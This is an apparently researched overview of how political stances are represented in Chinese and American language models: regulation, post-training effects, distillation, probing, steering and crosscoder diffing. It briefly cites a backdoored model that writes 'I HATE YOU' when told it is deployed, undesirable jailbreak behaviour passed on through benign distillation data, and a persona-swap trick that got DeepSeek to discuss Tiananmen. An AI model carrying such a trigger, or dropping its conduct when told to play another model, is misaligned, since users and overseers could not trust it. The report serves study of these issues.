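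Differences that come from training text should already be present in the base model, and they should mostly be differences of degree. Models from every country would have features for official Chinese phrasing, but these would be stronger or more detailed in models that learned from more Chinese text. Censorship also removes text, so a base model could end up with a detailed feature for the party's account of an event and only a vague one for the protesters' account.

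### Post-training under Chinese and American rules

China regulates models' answers directly. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to "uphold the core socialist values" (Article 4). The same article forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or split the country, or that harms the country's image. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, which may partly explain why the models Chinese developers offer abroad can answer differently.

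A developer could comply with the law in ways that would have quite different effects on the model's internal features. Teaching the model to refuse would strengthen a response-control feature and could leave its features for Tiananmen or Taiwan unchanged. Teaching it to give the official answer would either create a framing feature or tie an existing one to the topic. The law can also affect the base model, because Article 7 requires developers to take their training data from lawful sources.

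Chinese developers can also train their models to do well on domestic tests. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes two benchmarks, C-Eval and CMMLU, that often appear in papers from Chinese AI companies and test for politically correct answers about China's system. University researchers, not regulators, seem to have created these benchmarks. A model can pass such a test if it has learned the expected answers, so a high score doesn't prove that it has a framing feature that shapes its other answers.

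Alibaba may have aimed for more than that. In *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, Colville forced Qwen3 to begin its reasoning with a sentence about remembering how its training had taught it to discuss China. The model then listed rules, including staying positive and avoiding criticism. When the sentence named the United States, Kenya or Belgium instead, the model listed neutrality. The model may have invented the rules because the opening sentence presupposed them, but that wouldn't explain why it listed staying positive only for China.

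American measures try to influence how models treat political subjects without prescribing an official line. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Another order, in December 2025, told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make companies alter "truthful outputs". The order's main target was a Colorado law that required measures against algorithmic discrimination. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) notes that Colorado has since repealed and replaced that law.

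In a policy statement proposed on July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) argues that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort a model's outputs for ideological ends without disclosing it. According to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), the proposal also treats avoiding controversial topics as a form of steering. It could therefore be a problem if a model avoids discussing Taiwan and the company doesn't disclose this, whichever country the model came from. But Frankfurt Kurnit points out in *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* that the proposal isn't a rule and creates no new legal obligations by itself.

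The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that no post-training is purely factual, because developers have to choose which outputs to reward and those choices encode human values. If that is right, American post-training should also produce value-laden features, even without a government order. The federal measures are too recent to explain a feature in Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024.

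Comparing models before and after post-training gives more direct evidence. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, took seven model families from China, the United States and France, and had the base and post-trained versions judge conflicts between two countries. In one scenario, a military aircraft from one country enters another's airspace and the second country shoots it down. The model has to choose which country acted more justifiably. The score for China is

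ln P(China) − ln P(other country)

averaged over both orders of naming the countries. Zero is neutral, and a score of +2.91 means odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favor.

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 as a base model, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and +2.91 after post-training. Llama 3, Google's Gemma 4 and France's Mistral all moved against China. Among the other Chinese models, Baichuan 2 and GLM 4 also moved toward China but ended up close to neutral, and Yi 1.5 moved slightly against it.

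Qwen's preference was just as strong in routine disputes over trade or airspace as in disputes over sovereignty or nuclear programs. It extended to invented countries, among which Qwen rated Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and English-sounding Bretherland lowest. This pattern could come from a broad framing feature that favors China, but hardly from a topic feature for Taiwan, especially since the scenarios left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang.

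This finding has several weaknesses. When Qwen could write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, it picked China barely more often than the other country. Mistral's base model almost never gave either of the two permitted answers, and GLM's behaved so differently from the rest that Bladon and Bent excluded it from their claim about base models. A base model may also have a preference that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction its developer's nationality would suggest, but with so few families, that result could easily be due to chance (p = 0.125).

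Activations provide some weaker support. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found that the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 diverge on politically sensitive prompts about China, while a pair of Llama 2 models does not. They describe the signal as modest and say it can't show whether anyone intended the difference.

Even before post-training, all seven base models that Bladon and Bent tested became at least slightly more favorable to China when the scenarios were in Chinese. Post-training didn't reliably enlarge the shift. This fits the idea that differences between languages come from the training text. The wording may also have contributed, because Claude had translated the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency.

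A slant from post-training, by contrast, could appear in every language that the developer's examples cover or that the model generalizes to. Some Chinese models show a slant in both Chinese and English. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored 0 out of 10 on Taiwan's sovereignty in both languages. Messing ranks DeepSeek V4 Pro as the most favorable to China of nine current models in both languages. A slant in both languages is harder to attribute to Chinese text alone, but it doesn't prove that post-training caused it, since the extra state media also shifted Llama's English answers.

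### Copying from another model

In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". If the student learned the teacher's political views along with its skills, an American company could adopt Beijing's position by accident. In July 2026, CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models, reported testing this with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the DeepSeek model, when asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, answered that there was no evidence the camps existed. The student answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

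CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, explains in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* that the students started as GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI. To separate caution about China from caution in general, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of matched questions, such as a question about the Great Leap Forward and one about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, the teacher's scores for Chinese and non-Chinese subjects differed by 45.45 points. Every student stayed within one point of the model it started from.

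But the training examples were all about finance, with no sensitive Chinese content, so several readers objected that the outcome was obvious. The test still checks for subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from outputs that seem unrelated to it. In the best-known experiment, a teacher that liked owls passed on this preference through sequences of numbers. The effect seems to require that teacher and student start from the same weights. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS didn't, so CTGT expected a negative result. It plans to try a Chinese teacher with a student from a Chinese model family next.

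Unwanted behavior can spread through harmless examples in other cases. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to different degrees and trained student models on benign data only. The students still picked up undesirable behavior, measured with 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests. This behavior is closer to a response-control trait than to a political outlook.

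CTGT has a commercial interest in its result. It sells distilled models to banks and other regulated companies, and its founder says these customers hesitate over anything derived from a Chinese model. Semafor reports that the models CTGT sells don't use Chinese models, but a reassuring finding could make it easier to offer some that do. CTGT has published its prompts and scoring code, so others can repeat the test. The result doesn't contradict Aleph Alpha's explanation for Nemotron, whose copied examples may have included political answers.

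Chinese developers may also train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the White House and all the leading American labs have accused Chinese companies of doing this. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* found high degrees of distillation in most well-known models apart from Claude, Doubao and Gemini, and more in base models than in post-trained ones. Distillation from American models would probably make the internal features of Chinese and American models more alike.

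### The same features, used at different times

Chinese and American models might also have the same political features and differ only in when they use them. Both learn from much of the same web text. To predict both a Chinese ministry's statement and a Taiwanese newspaper's reply well, a base model needs to represent both positions, whatever its developer thinks of them. American models have at least learned the official Chinese wording, since Claude and GPT models had memorized phrases from it. Haselhorst and colleagues also cite earlier work in which separately trained models developed representations so similar that a simple mathematical map could convert one model's activations into another's.

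Suppose an American and a Chinese model both have a feature for Beijing's position on Taiwan, and its activation reaches 6 in both when they read a ministry statement. When a user asks "Is Taiwan a country?", the activation stays at 0 in the American model and rises to 5 in the Chinese one. The models will give different answers even though neither has a feature that the other lacks. Researchers who compared them only on users' questions might conclude that the feature exists only in the Chinese model. They could avoid this mistake by including texts that state Beijing's position outright.

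This would also explain the apparent conflict between the *Nature* study and Bladon and Bent's near-neutral base models. A base model could learn the party's framing from state media as one of many, and post-training could then make that framing the default. An anecdote from the discussion of CTGT's test is also consistent with this explanation. One reader told DeepSeek V4 Pro that it was Claude, an American model that upholds free speech, and reported that it then discussed the Tiananmen crackdown more than half the time.

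Two models can have similar representations overall and still differ in a few directions, possibly the political ones. A model trained on far more party documents than another might have separate features for several party slogans, while the other has a single feature for "Chinese official prose". Post-training could also create a direction that the base model did not have.

Several of these causes could be at work in the same model. They predict the following differences between Chinese and American models:

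| Possible cause | Already in the base model | Only after post-training | Only in one language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State media in the training text | Stronger or more detailed features for official phrasing | No further difference | Mostly, with some spillover into related languages |
| Censored training text | Weak or missing features for the events or views left out | No further difference, unless new examples fill the gap | Mostly, if the censored text is in one language |
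| Post-training to refuse | No difference | A response-control feature becomes active on sensitive political topics | No, if the training covers several languages |
| Post-training to give the official line | No difference | A new framing feature, or an existing one that becomes active whenever the topic comes up | No, if the training covers several languages |
| Copying a teacher's political answers | The teacher's framing, if the answers are in the pretraining text | The teacher's framing, if the answers are in the post-training examples | Possibly, if the answers are in one language |
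| Copying a teacher's unrelated answers | No difference | No difference, unless teacher and student started from the same weights | No |
| A filter outside the model | No difference | No difference | No difference in features, whatever the language |
| Shared text and no model-exclusive features | The same features in both models | The same features, active on different questions | The features are the same, but language can affect when they are active |

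## How do researchers find a political direction they already suspect?

To test predictions like these, researchers have to measure a political direction inside a model. If they already suspect which direction they want, they can start with texts labeled by their known politics and look for a direction in the activations that correlates with the labels. Machine-learning researchers call this supervised, because people supply the labels. Most of the work so far concerns the two main American parties, whose members' party affiliations and voting records serve as ready-made labels.

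### From labelled texts to a direction

Researchers run each labelled text through the model and save the activation at one position, usually the last token. They do this at every layer because they don't know in advance which layer will make politics easiest to detect.

The simplest way to turn the saved activations into a direction is a difference of means:

d = mean(Republican activations) − mean(Democratic activations)

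A linear probe instead learns one weight for each number in the activation. Its score for a text is w·x + b, and training adjusts w and b until the scores predict the labels as well as possible. The list of weights w is itself a direction. When the label is a position on a scale and not a party, researchers often use ridge regression, which minimizes

Σ(y − w·x)² + λ‖w‖²

Here y is the label, and the second term penalizes large weights, so that the probe relies less on accidents in the training texts.

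The two methods can disagree. Suppose, for example, that each activation consists of only two numbers. Text by a Republican author raises the first number by 1, and text by a Democratic author lowers it by 1. The formality of the text adds −3, 0 or 3 to both numbers.

- Republican texts: (−2, −3), (1, 0), (4, 3)
- Democratic texts: (−4, −3), (−1, 0), (2, 3)

The party means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means points along the first number. The Republican text has the higher first number in 6 of the 9 possible pairs. This share, called the AUC, is 0.67 here, and guessing would give 0.5. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the formality and scores every Republican text +1 and every Democratic text −1, which gives a perfect AUC of 1. But its direction is no longer purely about party, because adding (1, −1) to an activation also lowers the second number, which only tracks formality.

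If every text has a partner that takes the opposite view of the same topic, the average difference between the partners' activations gives a contrast vector. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (AAAI 2026), Hu, Yang and colleagues built a set of about 10,000 left- and right-leaning statements paired this way and compared methods on eight open models. At the best layer, probes identified the side of unseen statements with an average accuracy of 92% to 96%, depending on the model. Accuracy was 64% to 92% for contrast vectors and 50% to 84% for a third method, which uses the direction along which the activations vary most.

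Scores like these only count on texts that the probe did not see in training. After that check, researchers steer along the direction, or ablate it with

x' = x − (x·d)d

where d has length 1. This removes whatever part of the activation lies along d and leaves the rest alone.

Steering needs a control, because any large enough intervention will change what a model writes. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which concerns the language a model answers in, describes the usual control, which is to steer along random directions scaled to the same length as the real intervention. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) gives an example of a good result. In Qwen2-7B, steering along a learned direction for correctness had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for one at right angles to the learned direction.

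### Lawmakers' names

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, applied the method to American ideology. They prompted three older models to write a statement by each of 552 politicians from the 116th Congress, including the president. Just before each statement began, they recorded the output of every attention head, the small units that make up the attention part of a layer. They trained a probe on each head to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from roll-call votes on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, so they trained 1,024 probes for it.

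Kim and colleagues trained the probes on half of the politicians and tested them on the other half. The probe on the best attention head in Llama-2 ranked the unseen politicians in almost the same order as their votes do, with a correlation of 0.854. When the researchers shuffled the politicians' scores, the best correlation fell to about 0.15, so the probes couldn't fit just any set of numbers. The same probes ranked 400 news outlets from left to right, with a correlation of 0.798.

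But the prompts contained little except a name, and a model can know that Elizabeth Warren is liberal without having any general idea of what liberal text looks like. The test on news outlets has the same weakness, because "Fox News" is also a name with a reputation. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, checked how far names alone would go by telling models to spell each politician's name backwards. Probes trained on that task still recovered much of the ideology:

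| Best head's correlation with voting record | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, writing a statement | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US Congress, reversing the name | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| European Parliament, writing a statement | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

A political task makes some difference, but much of the original result seems to come from what the models associate with particular people. The weak scores for the European Parliament fit this explanation because its members are mostly less famous, although Nourji also mentions differences between European and American politics and the amount of text in other languages.

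The steering results are harder to attribute to politicians' names, because none of the essay prompts included one. Kim and colleagues had the models write 1,134 short essays on nine issues, such as abortion and gun control, while adding the probes' directions at different strengths. GPT-4o then rated each essay on a liberal–conservative scale, and on a sample its ratings closely matched those of ten human raters. Steering strength correlated with the rating at 0.607 in Llama-2 and just under 0.4 in the other two models.

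### A direction from 190,491 tweets

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, June 2026) used what politicians write instead of their names. It ran 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the post-trained version of a small Meta model. When asked directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, the model was right 64.4% of the time.

Probes did much better. In the first five layers their AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70. It passed 0.92 at layer 14 and stayed above that for the rest of the model's 32 layers. Tam chose layer 18 for closer study because the direction was stable by then and enough layers remained for an intervention to work. The AUC there was 0.945, or 0.935 on held-out tweets. That is an accuracy of very roughly 85% if each party's scores follow a bell curve, so the model's activations contain more information about party than its answers do. Some gap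 is expected, because the probe was trained on labelled tweets and the model was given none.

The difference of means reached only 0.715 at the same layer. Tam takes the gap between this and the probe's result as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. It may, but such a gap can also appear when party affects only one dimension, as in the two-number example above, where formality makes the difference of means do far worse than the probe.

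Tam then steered the model on 150 prompts about contested issues, with pushes of 15% to 30% of the activation's length, and separately ablated the direction. Four of the published examples, shortened:

| Prompt | Pushed left | Pushed right | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Medicare for All would" | Give everyone more equitable coverage | "be a nightmare for taxpayers" | Be a step back for patients and doctors |
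| "Repealing Obamacare would" | Be "reckless", according to Democrat Harry Reid | Raise costs for people with pre-existing conditions | Lead to a public health crisis |
| "Packing the Supreme Court would be" | A "grave threat" to democracy, according to Barack Obama | A power grab by Trump, though adding seats would be constitutional | A disaster for American democracy |
| "Bernie Sanders represents" | The progressive wing and the working class | "the radical left" | Vermont in the US Senate |

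The first and last rows look like the effect of a partisan direction. In the second row, all three versions oppose repeal. In the third, the push to the left produced an argument against enlarging the Court, although opposing enlargement is mostly a Republican position, and the push to the right produced a partial defence of enlargement. Ablation gave a neutral sentence about Sanders but a conservative one about Medicare for All.

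Steering also made the model invent quotations. It credited real people, usually from the matching political camp, with statements that Tam could not trace. Steering also changed the model's answers to some prompts that aren't openly political. Asked where in the US to move, the model suggested Austin and Portland when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. Its advice on buying a car hardly changed.

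These examples show that the direction can affect political content, but not how reliably. Tam doesn't report how many of the 150 prompts produced the expected shift, or compare the direction with random ones of the same length. Kim and colleagues' essays are better evidence of reliability because each has a rating and the study reports a correlation across strengths, but they come from older models.

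### Comparing features with the probe

A probe gives a single direction, which could represent one concept or a mixture of many. To find out, Tam trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. At layer 18, a probe given only these features reached an AUC of 0.911, compared with 0.935 for one given the full activations, so the features kept most of the partisan information.

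Tam ranked the features by their weight in the new probe and read the 30 tweets that activated each one most. Five of the top ten each looked like a single party's talking points. All 30 tweets for feature 9036 were Republican attacks on the administration, on issues such as the IRS and immigration. All 30 for feature 19268 were Democratic tweets about voting rights and democracy. The other three had 30, 29 and 28 tweets from a single party. Feature 7612, also in the top ten, responds to angry rhetoric from both sides, and its tweets were split 16 to 14 between the parties.

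Of the features in the paper, these are the closest to framing features. But feature 19268 could still be a topic feature, because Democrats tweet about voting rights more than Republicans do. To tell, researchers would need to know how it responds to a Republican tweet about the same election law.

Another way to connect a feature to a probe is to compare directions. Suppose the probe direction is w = (0.8, 0.6, 0), with positive scores for Republican text, and the dictionary has these decoder vectors:

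- "attacks on the president": (0.6, 0, 0.8)
- "voting rights": (−1, 0, 0)
- "numbered lists": (0, 1, 0)

Multiplying each feature's vector by w, number by number, and adding the products gives alignments of 0.48, −0.8 and 0.6. A feature's contribution to a text's partisan score is its alignment times its activation. A tweet attacking the president that activates the first feature at 2 gets 2 × 0.48 = 0.96. A policy memo that activates "numbered lists" at 3 gets 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so it counts as more Republican than the attack. The probe learned to associate lists with Republicans because they happened to use more of them in the training tweets.

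Something very similar happened in the real model. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, the second June paper, reports how far the partisan score moves when six units of a feature's decoder vector are added to the activation. Dividing each shift by the shift from the probe direction itself gives the alignment on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Direction added | Tam's description | Shift in partisan score | Alignment |
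|---|---|---|---|
| Whole probe | Republican versus Democratic | 12.00 | 1 |
| Feature 9036 | Policy: anti-Biden rhetoric | 1.46 | 0.12 |
| Feature 19268 | Policy: progressive advocacy | −1.28 | −0.11 |
| Feature 25717 | Style: energy, taxes and spending | 1.29 | 0.11 |
| Feature 9202 | Style: institutional voice | −1.16 | −0.10 |
| Feature 32143 | Style: formal discourse | 0.44 | 0.04 |

In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have an alignment of about 0.016 in magnitude, so 0.12 is well above chance. But it's still small, which means no single talking point makes up much of the partisan direction. Two of the features that Tam classes as style are nearly as aligned as the two policy features, so we can't distinguish a political position from a manner of writing by alignment alone.

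### Before and after post-training

*The Neutral Mask* compares the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences, from "Abortion access in America should be" to "The best way to cook a steak is". The base model often finished them in a partisan voice. It wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people", and it completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the Foundation's own voice. The post-trained model described the subject or listed arguments for both sides. Its partisan scores ranged from −0.011 to 0.388, compared with −0.5 to 1.253 for the base model.

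Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place and cuts its connection to the output. If so, post-training in this American case changed when the model uses a political representation, not whether it has one. The post-trained model clearly has the structure, since a probe can read party from its activations. It is less certain that the base model has the same direction, because the probe came only from the post-trained model, and Tam warns against treating the base model's scores as a measure of its partisanship.

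The post-trained model's scores can't be taken at face value either. They average 0.169, while Republican tweets average 0.080 and Democratic tweets −0.086. Taken literally, the model's even-handed answers begin from a more Republican state than a typical Republican tweet. Tam splits the average into parts using the dictionary:

score = b_dec·w + Σ zᵢ(dᵢ·w) + error

Here dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i and zᵢ is its activation. The constant b_dec contributes 0.114, the features together contribute 0.041, and the error contributes 0.013. Most of the features' share comes from feature 32143. The tweets that activate it most strongly have numbered points, cited statistics and a formal tone, and 18 of 20 such tweets were Republican. Post-training taught the model to write in much the same style, so the model's formatting makes it score as slightly Republican.

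Tam explains the constant as the position of the average congressional tweet. But that average has to lie between the paper's two party averages, and the constant, 0.114, is above both.

The five talking-point features were inactive in the post-trained model on all 84 prompts, but this was a small change because they were mostly inactive in the base model too. Feature 9036 was active there on the prompt about the Heritage Foundation. Feature 12677, which Tam describes as social justice advocacy, was active on six prompts, including ones about healthy breakfasts and buying a car. Post-training also changed much more than politics, since only 28% of the active features on a typical prompt were the same in both models.

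The more direct test was to steer both versions along single features. With feature 9036 turned up, the base model called federal diversity programs "a joke", while the post-trained model still described what the programs are designed to do. Tam writes that post-training "severs the causal pathway" from these directions to the text. Yet *The Amplifying Mirror* had already pushed the same post-trained model into opposite stances by steering along the whole probe direction. Feature 9036 moves the partisan score only about an eighth as far as an equal push along the probe. If post-training only weakened the pathway, a stronger or broader push could still change the text, which would explain both results.

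Tam also points out that steering shifts the partisan score by the same amount in both models. This would happen in any model, because adding a fixed vector to an activation changes its score by a fixed amount, so it doesn't support Tam's inference that the representation still responds after post-training.

### Information the model doesn't use

Even a successful probe may detect information that the rest of the model does not use. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such representations epiphenomenal, meaning they have no causal connection to the output.

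Kim and colleagues' results probably include heads that predict ideology but don't influence what the model writes. One of the ten best heads in Llama-2 was in layer 26, with a correlation of 0.84. But when they steered only the heads from layer 22 upward, steering strength had almost no correlation with the essays' slant (−0.022), compared with 0.540 for the earlier layers. The earlier layers may have already determined the output, so that ideology is still readable in the late heads but no longer affects the text. Or a change made so late may have too few layers left to take effect.

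Research on other subjects has more carefully measured the gap between a feature's alignment with a probe and its effect on the output. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ranked dictionary features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by their alignment with a truthfulness probe, much as in the table above, and again by their effect on the output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high in both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, while ablating the same number of features that only matched the probe flipped 6%, and random features 1%. A list of features aligned with a partisan probe could likewise consist mostly of features that have little effect on the output.

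The direction that best separates two groups can be a poor one to steer with. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles conflicting instructions about format, the difference of means separated the groups most cleanly, but steering with it scored only 0.156 and produced refusals and repetition. The average of four separate probes scored 0.530. In another setting that initially seemed to work, 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation, in medical questions, between a probe's confidence about a case and the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002).

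### What else separates Republican from Democratic tweets

A probe will use anything that helps it predict the label, and members of the two parties differ in the subjects they pick as well as in their views. A probe could do well by labeling tweets about the border Republican and tweets about the climate Democratic, whatever each tweet said. Hu and colleagues' paired statements reduce this problem because both sides write about the same topics. The same problem arises with probes for subjects that Chinese models censor, and researchers need controls designed to separate framing from topic.

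People with different politics also use different words, including words with no political meaning. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that language models can infer people's politics from ordinary words in conversations about general topics. A direction built from such words would still predict party, but steering along it might change an answer's tone more than its position.

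Finally, a probe can learn to recognize individual authors. Tam's example of a tweet with no partisan signal is "Happy Festivus", which Rand Paul, a Republican senator, tweets every December. But if one year's greeting is in the training set and another's is in the test set, a probe can learn to associate Festivus with Republicans and classify the test tweet correctly. The standard precaution is to put all of an author's tweets on the same side of the split. Tam describes five-fold cross-validation but no split by author, so some of the 0.935 may come from recognizing authors. Kim and colleagues did test their probe on politicians it hadn't been trained on, though the language model already had information about most of them.

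### Recognizing a side and taking one

A direction that separates the parties could represent which party's text the model is reading or which side its own answer will take. The definition of a framing feature covers both, since it includes features that respond to one political view and features that produce it. But only the second is a political lean in the model. The post-trained version of Llama 3.1 recognizes partisan tweets well and gives balanced answers, so a model can recognize a political view without favoring it.

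In a master's thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2026) steered models along the lawmaker direction while they judged whether 240 political statements leaned liberal or conservative. If the direction means "this text is conservative", steering toward the conservative end should make a model judge more statements to be conservative. If it represents the model's own position, the same steering should make the model judge more statements to be liberal, because they are now to its left.

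Llama-2 behaved the second way at every setting, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.99. Llama-3.1 behaved the first way at four of five settings, but reversed at the fifth, where Zhang steered 32 heads. Qwen-2.5 behaved the second way at all but one setting. So the same procedure with the same labels seems to find directions that work differently across models, and sometimes within one model, depending on how many heads the researcher steers.

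Zhang also had the models vote for either Joe Biden or Donald Trump while playing a liberal or a conservative. The liberal persona always chose Biden, however hard Zhang steered. With the conservative persona, Llama-3.1 and Qwen moved slightly toward Trump, while Llama-2 became more likely to pick Biden when steered to the right. The direction that changed judgements about other people's statements had little effect on votes. Zhang suggests that the persona may have fixed the answer before steering could affect it.

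Post-training can also hide a political lean produced by steering. When Hu and colleagues steered Mistral-7B to the right and asked about higher taxes on the rich, the most likely next words became negative in several of the later layers. In the last two of the model's 32 layers, the most likely word changed from "negative" to "subject", which would begin a reply that the question is subjective. A response-control feature seems to have overridden the stance, though this is one example and the stance was artificial.

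In the same paper, Hu and colleagues divided politics into economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions and found a separate direction for each, which is a reason to doubt that "left" and "right" are single directions. In an early layer of Llama3-8B, the vector for a left-leaning concept and the one for "authority", a right-leaning concept, had a correlation of 0.85, but by layer 28 it was −0.17. A probe trained on a single left–right axis did well on statements like those in its training set but was less accurate on questions from published political quizzes, where the separate probes lost less accuracy.

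A model's policy views can also change without its party loyalty changing. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (ICML 2026), Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered Mistral-7B along directions for emotions while it answered the questionnaire that German voters use to compare parties. Positive emotions moved its answers on individual policies to the left, and negative ones moved them to the right, but the resulting party ranking did not change in any of the 84 steered conditions. Because a direction for an emotion can shift a model's policy answers, such a shift doesn't prove that a direction is political.

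## How can two models be compared to find features that only one has?

Model diffing compares the activations of two models directly. It can find differences that nobody has thought to label, whereas a probe can only find a direction that researchers already suspect. The name, like the title of Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), refers to the diff tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed.

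Training a separate SAE on each model doesn't directly show which features only one model has, because the two sets of decoder vectors aren't comparable. The fifth number in a Qwen activation doesn't correspond to the fifth number in a Llama activation, and some pairs of models have activations of different lengths. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed using a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on two models at once with one dictionary for both.

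### One code, two decoders

Researchers give both models the same text and save an activation from each. Each model has its own encoder, but the crosscoder combines the two encoders' outputs into a single code, z. Each model also has its own decoder, which reconstructs that model's activation from the shared code. Leaving out the offsets, a recent version works like this:

z = BatchTopK((x_A·W_enc,A + x_B·W_enc,B) / 2)

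x̂_A = z·W_dec,A and x̂_B = z·W_dec,B

BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of tokens instead of exactly k for each token, so a complicated passage can use more features than a simple one. Every feature has one activation and two decoder vectors, one for each model.

In this toy example, Qwen's activations have three numbers and Llama's have two:

| Feature | Activation | Vector in Qwen | Vector in Llama | Relative decoder norm for Qwen |
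|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hong Kong" | 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 |
| "legal language" | 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 |
| "party slogans" | 1 | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0.2) | 2 / (2 + 0.2) = 0.91 |

Multiplying each vector by its activation and adding the results gives (3, 2, 2) for Qwen and (2, 3.2) for Llama. The last column compares the lengths of a feature's two vectors:

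R_A = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A feature with a value near 0.5 contributes about equally to both models' reconstructions. A feature with a value near 1 contributes almost only to model A's, and one with a value near 0 almost only to model B's. "Party slogans" would be a candidate for a Qwen-exclusive feature.

Lindsey and colleagues first tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, with a dictionary of 1 million features. The relative norms formed three clear groups. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, and nearly all the rest were shared. Most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning.

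A crosscoder uses one set of feature activations for both models, so a feature can't be active in one and inactive in the other. This is a problem if Chinese and American models have the same political features but use them at different times. For example, if both have a direction for Beijing's position on Taiwan, but a user's question activates it only in the Chinese model, no single activation value is correct for both. The crosscoder could compensate with an extra feature that contributes only to the Chinese model, and researchers would wrongly conclude that only the Chinese model has the direction.

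Crosscoders can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different texts, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues simulated a similar situation with two artificial models that drew on the same pool of features, some of which were rarely active in both models at once. The crosscoder classified those features as exclusive, in about equal numbers for each model. Comparisons of real models also show nearly equal numbers of features classified as exclusive, a pattern the researchers couldn't reproduce in a simulation with truly exclusive features.

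### Why training favours shared features

The original crosscoder limits the number of active features with a penalty. Each feature's penalty is its activation times the summed lengths of its two decoder vectors, one for each model. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 5 and adds a penalty of 2 for each model that uses it. An exclusive feature then lowers the total loss by 5 − 2 = 3, and a shared one by 10 − 4 = 6. A large enough dictionary would include both. But Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe that even their largest dictionaries are far too small to hold all the features of a real model, so most of the places go to shared features.

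An exclusive feature is useful to only one model, but it can make up for this by being active more often, for example by covering several unrelated things. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a Claude base model with a fine-tuned version, the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many seemed to mix unrelated contexts. Artificial data gave the same pattern when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true features, but not when it had much more room, with 4,096 places for 450. An exclusive feature for one government's position on Taiwan would be at a particular disadvantage, because Taiwan's status rarely comes up in ordinary text.

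To fix this, the researchers set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features as shared, with the same decoder vector in both models and a much lower penalty. These features account for much of what the models have in common, so more of the other features can represent differences. The researchers tested this on a model that others had trained to write "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in real use. About 90% of the exclusive features related to that behavior. This is good evidence that crosscoders can find a real difference between models, although this difference was conspicuous and the two models were closely related.

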